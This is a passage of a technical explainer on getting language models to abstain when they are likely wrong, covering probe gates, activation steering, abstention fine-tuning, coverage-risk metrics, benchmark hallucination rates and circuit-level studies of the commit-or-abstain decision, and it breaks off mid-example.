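# Making language models abstain from their internal uncertainty signals: probe gates, activation steering and knowledge-boundary training

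## What these methods do and how they are measured

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question because its answer would probably be wrong or because nobody could know the answer. It may say "I don't know" or ask for a missing detail. Refusing a harmful request is a separate behaviour, although the two can look alike. While a model works towards an answer, its internal state often contains usable evidence that the answer will be wrong, yet the model gives the answer anyway. Researchers use these internal uncertainty signals in three ways: they overrule the model from outside, alter its internal state while it writes, or retrain it.

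*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Suppose a model assumes a 10 kg dog without saying so and replies "50 mg", while a small classifier reading the model's internal state at the end of the question gives a probability of 0.88 that the question has no answer. The reply and the probability are hypothetical, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same pattern in reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. Their internal states distinguish problems that have a solution from those that don't, yet the models fail to abstain when there is no solution.

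### Three routes from signal to abstention

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Each layer computes its numbers from those of the layer below, and the model turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Anything the model has computed about the dog question by the time it starts to reply must be in these lists.

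A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off a hidden state. The usual kind is linear. Write h for the hidden state. The probe has one weight for each number in h, collected in a list w, plus a constant b, and it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h is a weighted sum, and the sigmoid function σ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. In the dog example, a sum of 2 gives 0.88. To find w and b, a researcher collects hidden states from questions labeled "answerable" or "unanswerable" and fits the probe to them. This does not change the language model's weights.

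A probe gate is a rule outside the model that compares the probe's score with a threshold, say 0.7. When the score is higher, the gate discards "50 mg" and returns an abstention. The model itself would still have given the wrong dose. Some gates read the hidden state before the model has written anything, which saves the computation of generating an answer. Others read it at the answer's tokens, after the model has generated them. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "selective answering" for any system that generates first and then withholds answers with low confidence scores, whether or not the scores come from a probe.

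Activation steering changes the hidden state h that the model uses to decide whether to answer. During generation, the researcher replaces h at one or more layers with h + αv, where v is a fixed direction called the steering vector and α sets the strength of the change. Usually, v is a difference in means, the average hidden state over prompts where the model abstains minus the average over prompts where it answers. With a suitable α, the model writes that it needs the dog's weight. If α is too small, the model still answers "50 mg", and if α is too large, it may say it doesn't know the capital of France.

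Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In its simplest form, abstention training pairs questions that the model can answer with their answers and the rest with "I don't know", then trains the model to produce those replies. Afterwards, the model itself produces the abstaining reply, without an outside rule or an added vector. Fine-tuning therefore replaces the model's earlier decision about whether to answer rather than bypassing it.

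Training a model to decide whether to answer changes the weights that also produce its answers, so it can make those answers worse. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured this effect in six open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger system. After fine-tuning on the labels alone, the models kept on average 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, they kept on average all of their original performance.

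A separate probe cannot do such damage, because it does not change the solver, but it chose less well in the tests. On mathematics, the probe had a macro-F1 of 0.70 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.71 for a 4-billion one, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms for each of the two choices and averages the results; 1 is perfect. These results cover only one probe design on two small models, so they don't settle which method is better, but they show why someone might accept the risk of retraining.

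Who can use each method depends on their access to the model. A gate has to read activations and steering has to change them, but customers of a commercial model can usually only send and receive text, so only the developer can gate or steer it. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a training service offered by the developer. As a result, nearly all published evidence concerns models with downloadable weights, many of them small.

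### Two kinds of not knowing

The dog question is unanswerable because no model, however much text it was trained on, can work out the dose from the information given. A question about the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century botanist does have an answer, recorded in some archive. A small model gets it wrong, but a larger one may get it right. Studies often label both kinds of question "unknown", although they need different labels and a method that handles one may not help with the other.

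Whether a question is unanswerable depends only on the question, so a dataset builder can label it once for every model. One way to make such a question is to delete the facts from a mathematics problem and leave only the final question. Whether a model fails on an answerable question also depends on the model, and finding out takes repeated tries. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it gets right with some consistency from those it does not, and where to draw it is partly a matter of convention. Yang and colleagues sampled five attempts per question. They counted an open-ended mathematics question as within the model's ability if one attempt succeeded, but required three successes in multiple-choice science because a lucky guess is easier there. They also had to sample again after training, because the boundary had moved.

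Wrong answers can be uncertain or confident. If the model answers the same question several times, an uncertain error changes (1843, then 1851, then 1839), while a confident error stays the same. Comparing repeated samples can therefore expose uncertain errors but helps little with confident ones. How much a probe adds depends a good deal on whether hidden states are better at revealing confident errors.

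*AbstentionBench* mostly tests the unanswerable kind. Kirichenko and colleagues, at Meta, assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, mixed with others that do not. They sorted the cases into six scenarios:

- questions with no agreed answer
- false premises
- subjective questions
- contexts that lack a needed fact (the dog)
- questions whose intent is unclear
- questions about events after the model's training data ends

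The last group doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because the questions have answers but the model's knowledge of them is out of date. The main metric is recall, which is how often the model abstained when it should have. A smaller language model judged each reply, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two models trained for reasoning did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics and science, the subjects their training had targeted. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one open model, Tülu 3, through its training stages. Recall tended to rise through the early stages in most scenarios, then dropped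 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They suspect that rewarding correct answers trains a model to answer definitely.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written working but still gave a definite final answer, which bears directly on hidden signals. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), though the researchers doubt that it repairs the underlying reasoning. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the measured levels are weak evidence about today's best systems.

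### Coverage, risk and misleading scores

Abstaining reduces the number of questions a system answers, and any fair measurement has to include that reduction. Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

A model that answers all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 800 right has 100% coverage and 20% risk. If a gate is added whose probe flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and, by mistake, 80 of the 800 right ones, the system gives 780 answers, 60 of them wrong. Coverage falls to 78% and risk to 7.7%. Losing the 80 right answers is over-abstention, a term that also covers abstaining on answerable questions in general.

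The same gate withholds more right answers for each wrong one it catches when the questions are easier. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the probe again flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, the gate withholds 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, or nearly three right answers for each wrong one.

Many studies evaluate the probe on its own, using AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold or on how common errors are, so it can be identical in the two cases just worked through. A high AUROC means that a good gate may be possible, but it does not show how many right answers that gate will withhold.

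The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve, ∫ r(c) dc from 0 to 1, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For a model with 20% errors, withholding answers at random leaves risk at 20% at every level of coverage, so the area is 0.20. A perfect gate would withhold every wrong answer before any right one, so its risk would be zero up to 80% coverage and then climb to 20% at full coverage, for an area of about 0.02.

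An abstention-trained model normally has no threshold to move. It answers some fixed share of the questions and so gives a single point on the plot. Comparing it with a gate by any one overall score goes wrong easily, as Zhang and colleagues show with two imaginary models, one that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of 10,000 questions:

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
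|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Abstentions | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Right, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Right, share of answers given | 99% | 90% |
| Right minus wrong, share of all questions | 4.9% | 64% |

The cautious model does better on two of the four percentage scores and worse on the other two. The three scores that cover all questions treat abstentions differently. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers counts it as a right one, and the difference between the two scores counts it as halfway between right and wrong. Accuracy on the answers given ignores abstentions. A system could cut its share of wrong answers by abstaining at random. The bolder model might also reach 99% accuracy on the answers it gave if it answered only the 5% of questions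 where its confidence was highest.

Zhang and colleagues set the gate's threshold so that it answers the same share of questions as the trained model (matched coverage), and then compare the two risks. Even then, one method can have a lower risk because its answers are better, because it chooses better which ones to withhold, or both.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on factual questions with established answers in business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This denominator is unusual because it excludes fully correct answers, so the rate roughly measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

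Some leading models guess often, but rates vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

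OpenAI's rate had dropped steeply before it rose slightly again. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an older set of questions. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had removed questions that were public or had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

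A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the board, at 8%. The rate can also change with effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

The benchmark also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these, coverage and risk follow by arithmetic, provided that partial answers are rare enough to ignore:

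| Model | Right, of all questions | Net score | Wrong, of all questions | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 67 | about 12% | about 91% | about 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 54 | about 5% | about 63% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 46 | about 2% | about 50% | about 4% |

Fable 5.2 gives the most right answers and has the best net score. It also guesses on more than half of the questions it doesn't know the answer to, and its answers are about three times as likely to be wrong as Argon's. These results don't show which model is best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To compare that, we would need Fable 5.2's risk when it answers only the half of the questions it is surest of, but the benchmark records only one level of coverage for each setting.

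## How a model comes to answer despite signs that it should not

A language model produces an abstention the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. Before the first word of a reply, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. For the dog question, "50" would begin an answer, while "Unfortunately" would probably begin an abstention. Steering and fine-tuning are meant to change which of these tokens the model produces, while a gate overrides the result.

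### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how close the contest is. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", and all other tokens, which they treated as beginning an answer. To find the abstention tokens, they ran their models on 1,000 unanswerable questions set aside for the purpose, collected the first tokens of replies that matched a list of abstaining phrases, and checked the result by hand. The commit-abstain margin for an input x is

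Δ(x) = (highest logit among answer tokens) − (highest logit among abstention tokens),

read at the last token of the input, before the model writes anything. At zero or above, the model leans toward answering. Probabilities grow exponentially with logits, so even small margins can be decisive. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the likeliest opening of an answer about 26 times (e^3.25) as probable as the likeliest opening of an abstention.

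The study covers ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and three benchmarks. KUQ has open-ended questions with no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, though its builders sometimes removed one. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases, so the decision is almost settled once the model has read the question.

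The margin also separates answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Its AUROC averaged 0.81 over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, from 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.91 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Since the model computes its logits from the final hidden state, that state must carry at least as much information about answerability as the margin does. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. The share was 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

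The models also erred in the other direction, leaning toward abstaining on 32% of the held-out test questions that had an answer. Requiring a margin of 2 instead of 0 before a model may answer would catch more of the unanswerable questions, but it would also raise that 32%.

### An early push and a late correction

To see where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues split it into parts. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that transforms the information at each position. All of these components add their outputs to the same running hidden state. The margin is therefore a sum,

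Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x),

where v_k is the contribution of component k and κ collects the few terms that belong to no component. To get v_k, the researchers took the component's output and measured how far it points toward the top answer token and away from the top abstention token. A positive v_k favors answering. (The sum is exact only if one holds fixed the rescaling that the model applies to its last hidden state, as they did.)

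A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters, because other components may make up for its loss. So the researchers attached a gate to every component, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. These gates are separate from the probe gates that withhold answers. With the model's own weights frozen, the researchers trained all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training from that point twice, once with a pressure pushing every gate toward 1 and once with a pressure toward 0. Most gates followed the pressure. The researchers labeled a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under the pressure to open.

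The components that resisted make up what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%), and about a quarter of the circuit's components are MLP sublayers.

The two groups act at different depths. Contributions in favor of answering accumulate through the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions where the model eventually abstains. After that point, the contributions turn sharply negative if the model abstains. When it wrongly answers, they keep rising until about 90% of the depth and then fall, too late or too little to bring the margin below zero. The components appear in a similar order. Two thirds of the way through each of the ten models, more than twice as many commitment-promoting components have appeared as abstention-promoting ones, and the numbers become nearly equal only near the end.

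The label "abstention-promoting" can mislead, though. Roughly, a gate closes when its component adds more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, whatever the sign of the contribution. If a component with a closed gate pushes toward abstention, it pushes harder on answerable questions, whereas a component that detected missing information would push harder on unanswerable ones. The gating results alone therefore don't show that these components detect missing information, and removing and amplifying them gives better evidence.

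When the researchers removed the abstention-promoting components, flips from abstaining to answering (17.1%) outnumbered flips the other way (7.8%). AUROC fell by only 0.03 on average, since most of the flipped questions had been close to the boundary between answering and abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for equally many random components. In Qwen 3.5 4B, it fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. Unexpectedly, removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more. Most of the information about answerability seems to sit in the components that favor answering, which push harder when an answer exists. If so, the internal sign that a question is unanswerable is largely a weaker push to answer, and only in small part a separate signal to abstain.

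Amplifying the components moved behavior in the expected direction but did not make the models better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. With the abstention-promoting components at up to three times their normal strength, false answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, while false abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplifying the commitment-promoting group had the opposite effect. At ten times normal strength, that group nearly eliminated false abstentions, but even a thousandfold increase in the abstention-promoting group left many false answers in place. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late correction is intrinsically too weak. The extreme settings are weak evidence for this, because a component at a thousand times its strength overwhelms everything else in the hidden state, which never happens in normal use. The moderate settings are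 more informative, and there one error fell about as much as the other rose.

These findings concern unanswerable questions. The researchers did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when the botanist was born, and their circuit may play a different role in those cases or no role at all.

### Familiar names

A more specific account for questions about people, films and places is that the model answers because it recognizes the name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

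They then read the hidden state at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network rewrites a hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and many features track a recognizable property. The researchers compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown entities, and kept those that separated the two for all four types. The best of these features lie in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature is active on "Wilson Brown" (a made-up player), "Michael Joordan" and the movie "20 Angry Men", and another is active on LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

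To test whether the features cause abstention, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Without intervention, it abstained on some of them. When they added the direction of the "unknown" feature to the hidden states, the model abstained on almost all of them and also declined to answer about a famous player. Adding the "known" direction reduced abstention slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, abstention dropped steeply. Random features served as a control. The effects were weaker in the two larger models, and the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state itself, so the tests are better evidence that these directions can change abstention than of how much they normally affect it.

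The features also affect recall. Adding the "unknown" direction at the name made the attention heads that normally fetch facts about an entity attend to it less. The researchers found the features in the base model, which had no chat training, but the same features control abstention in the chat model. Chat training apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to the phrase "I don't know".

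Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to have a similar mechanism in which abstention is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, unless features for familiar names and topics suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a record of him. Artificially strengthening the familiarity features makes it name a sport more or less at random. For Michael Jordan, the familiarity features are active without intervention, and the model answers "Basketball". This account is incomplete, because these effects require large changes, and strengthening the "unknown name" features is not enough to make the model abstain about Jordan.

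When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the same model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and this familiarity with the person led the model to answer even though it couldn't recall a paper of his. Suppressing those features eventually made it abstain.

In the commit-abstain circuit, the push to answer comes first and the correction later, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku abstention is the default and familiarity suppresses it. These findings need not conflict, because they concern different models and different questions, but they locate the error differently. For many of the unanswerable questions, the model had evidence against answering, but it was outweighed by the push to answer. In the Karpathy case, the evidence itself was wrong, and a probe that had learned to detect familiarity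 would have allowed the answer.

A signal closer to the answer might do better. Ferrando and colleagues also searched at the end of the prompt for features that separate right from wrong answers, excluding questions on which the model abstained. The best one in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, had an AUROC of 0.73. It is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

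### Why training favors an answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace the problem to what training and testing reward. Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and use the model to sort them by calling a statement valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

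(rate of generated errors) ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ.

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training data. For birthdays, each correct date has 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is small. After normal pretraining, δ should also be small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore produce some false ones, even if its training text contained no errors. In a simplified setting, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

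Later training could correct this by teaching the model to abstain, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Under plain accuracy, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a test instead gives t points for abstaining, the model scores best by answering only when p is above t. If abstaining earns nothing but an error loses L points, the threshold is L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

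Kalai and colleagues found that most popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers also had four leading models of late 2025 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who picks models by accuracy would reject this safeguard. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for a wrong answer.

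The mathematics of the scoring is beyond dispute, but how strongly it shapes a given model depends on what the developer optimizes, which the argument doesn't measure. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 abstained less after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which fits the explanation well. A reward for guessing would also favor weakening the late push toward abstention, but it wouldn't favor erasing the information about uncertainty. That would explain why the uncertainty signal can be read from a model that answers anyway. This last step is conjecture, since Nguyen and colleagues examined only finished models. Incentives to guess also can't explain why those models leaned toward abstaining on a third of the answerable questions.

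### Evidence that models do act on their confidence

Models do use their internal signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, argue that whether a model abstains depends mainly on its confidence. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first phase, the model had to pick one, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, adjusted to match actual accuracy. In the second phase, they added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

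GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it abstained in the second. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easy it was to find relevant text in Wikipedia. At 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain, and its likelihood of abstaining changed gradually on either side. In a further phase, the researchers told the model what level of confidence to require. It abstained more often as that level rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time when the instructions required only 46% confidence.

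They ran a causal test on Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose hidden states they could change. They built a steering vector from 50 questions the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. Steering the model toward low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of new questions, while steering it toward high confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%. In a statistical breakdown, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice accounted for 26%.

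This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers used the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of the abstention option both to define high confidence and to measure shifts in confidence. That gap is nearly the same as the commit-abstain margin. Since Gemma always picked the most probable option, it abstained exactly when the gap was negative, so a shift in the gap explains abstention almost by definition. The second-phase result is stronger evidence because the researchers measured confidence before they introduced an abstention option.

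Even there, GPT-4o used its confidence poorly. Without the option to abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right. With it, the model got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong and abstained on 56.6%. Risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell only from 36.3% to 30.9%, which is not much better than withholding answers at random. On a separate set of questions, the model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 for telling right answers from wrong ones. An outside rule that withheld the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence should have left a much smaller share of errors.

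The finding may also not apply to some models. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. The four models they kept abstained on 27% to 82%. All the models had to reply with only an option, without reasoning first.

A model's confidence can also be a poor guide to whether it is right. In Gemma, hidden states just before the answer predicted the model's confidence well but barely predicted its correctness (an AUROC of 0.59), and the researchers found no evidence that any further information about correctness influenced abstention. Such a model can abstain whenever its confidence is low and still give wrong answers when its confidence is high.

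### Abstention that the prompt produces

A model may also abstain because of a question's wording. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. Every problem still had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano did worst, with its accuracy falling from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two datasets.

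The models abstained almost as often when "Cerulean" or "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", and one generated an explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect. Part of GPT-4o's caution in the confidence experiment may have a similar cause, though that prompt also urged the model to be cautious and the questions were harder.

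When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the abstained problems right. Ling and colleagues take this to mean that the models could answer all along, but guessing between true and false would already give 50%. A model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed at the rest would score about 66%. Similarly, an automatic reader of the models' written reasoning found the right conclusion in 41% of the cases that ended in "Unknown". So much of this abstention was needless, though much of it probably reflected real difficulty. The models abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and they chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer.

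The researchers also converted the hidden state at each layer of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Adding the "Unknown" option raised that answer's probability mainly in the later layers, and most in the instruction-trained version. In the Gemma 4 family, small instruction-trained models abstained needlessly more often than their base versions, but the gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The push toward abstention comes late, as in the commit-abstain circuit, but here it occurs on questions that have answers, so strengthening it on all questions would be a poor fix.

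### What a bypass can repair

A probe gate helps when the hidden state separates good answers from bad ones better than the model's own choice does. The commit-abstain results show this most clearly. The model loses information by adding everything into one margin, and a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the separate contributions chose better than the margin did. An outside rule could also help GPT-4o, which has a good confidence score but uses it loosely. When the signal is wrong, as with a familiar name or a confident error, a gate that reads it will repeat the mistake, so the gate needs a different signal or a way to look the answer up.

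A gate that can only withhold answers also leaves the model's needless abstentions in place. On 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, a model with the ten models' average error rates would wrongly answer about 148 of the unanswerable questions and wrongly abstain on about 160 of the answerable ones. A perfect gate would stop the 148 wrong answers, but the 160 abstentions would remain. To correct those abstentions, a system must also be able to overrule them, by making the model answer again without the option to abstain, steering it toward answering, or retraining it.

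## Gates: a classifier on activations decides whether the answer is given

A researcher building a gate first decides what its probe should predict. A probe trained to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones may block an answer about the dose for the dog of unknown weight, but it isn't trained to detect a wrong birth year for the botanist, since that question is answerable. A probe trained on right and wrong answers is also trained to detect that kind of error, but the researcher has to collect and grade new answers for each new model.

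A label based on one graded answer is noisy, since a model that gets a question right once may get it wrong on the next try. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, had each model answer every training question ten times and trained the probe to predict the share of wrong answers, so a question with seven wrong answers gets the label 0.7. For a probe that reads only the question, these labels gave a higher AUROC than single-answer labels in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the same AUROC in the other two. The largest gain was from 0.54 to 0.63. The method requires ten times as much generation, but only while collecting the labels.

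### Reading before or after the answer

The next choice is which hidden states the probe reads. If the gate reads the last token of the question, the system can pass the question to a search engine or a stronger model without generating an answer first. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) found that such a probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time the models needed to write 100 tokens. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that in larger open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a linear probe on the question was better than the models' stated confidence at predicting whether the answer would be correct.

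This kind of probe scores the question, though, not the answer. If a model gets a question right six times out of ten, all ten answers get the same score, so the gate withholds all of them or none. A probe on the answer's own tokens can in principle separate the right answers from the wrong ones. But it can't score an answer until the model has generated it, so the system must either make the user wait or display text it may later withdraw.

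Miftakhova and Zaytsev tested both positions on five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, the AUROCs were:

| What supplies the score | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer: the model's stated confidence | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Before the answer: linear probe | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Before the answer: attention probe | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
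| After the answer: linear probe | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| After the answer: attention probe | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With the better probe, waiting for the answer barely helped on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It helped most on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from several documents and can make mistakes in doing so.

The two probes differ in how they treat a text of many tokens. The linear probe averages the hidden states of all tokens. The attention probe learns a list of numbers q and gives token j the weight

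a_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k),

so that tokens whose hidden states align with q count for more. It then adds up the weighted hidden states and applies the usual linear formula to the sum. In a question about the botanist, most of the weight might fall on the name.

The comparison may put linear probes at a disadvantage, because the one in the table reads only the last layer, while Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that middle layers are usually among the most informative. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the linear probe read its best layer, chosen on validation data. It still did worse in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset than a method that inserts a few learned vectors into the model's input before probing.

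### Setting the threshold

Researchers need to set the gate's threshold on questions the probe wasn't trained on, because a probe looks better on its training questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) choose a target, such as "at most 10% of answers wrong", and then use held-out questions to find the most lenient threshold that meets it.

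One study compared a right-or-wrong probe with semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. When the model confidently repeats the same wrong answer, the entropy is zero. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen3 4B gave many zero-entropy answers, some right and some wrong. The probe still tended to score the wrong ones as riskier, so hidden states do reveal some confident errors. The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.81 against 0.88). A simple combination of the two scores generally did best.

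A system with a good AUROC could still miss a strict error target. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy scores achieved a 15% error rate only when the system abstained on nearly everything, and thresholds tuned for strict targets left far more errors than intended. Adding the probe brought the error rate much closer to the target, but it did not reliably help on the hardest of the three question sets, which was medical.

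A researcher may limit false alarms, the right answers that the gate withholds, instead of setting a target for wrong answers. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the minimum number of held-out cases needed for such a limit. To be 95% confident that the gate withholds no more than 5% of right answers, one needs at least 59 right answers for calibration. The threshold is then the highest of their 59 scores. It is too low only if all 59 fall below the top 5% of scores for right answers, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This limit does not ensure that the gate will catch any wrong answers.

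Gao's own probes monitor AI agents for unsafe actions, but the same statistics apply to abstention gates. One probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold set for 5% false alarms. Thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. False alarms also accumulate over repeated checks, which is a problem for any gate that checks every token. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, ten independent checks raise at least one false alarm in 40% of cases.

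### The same gate on two sets of questions

The same probe, which catches 70% of wrong answers at a 10% false-alarm rate, could be run on two sets of 1,000 questions, one where the model gets 500 wrong and one where it gets 100 wrong.

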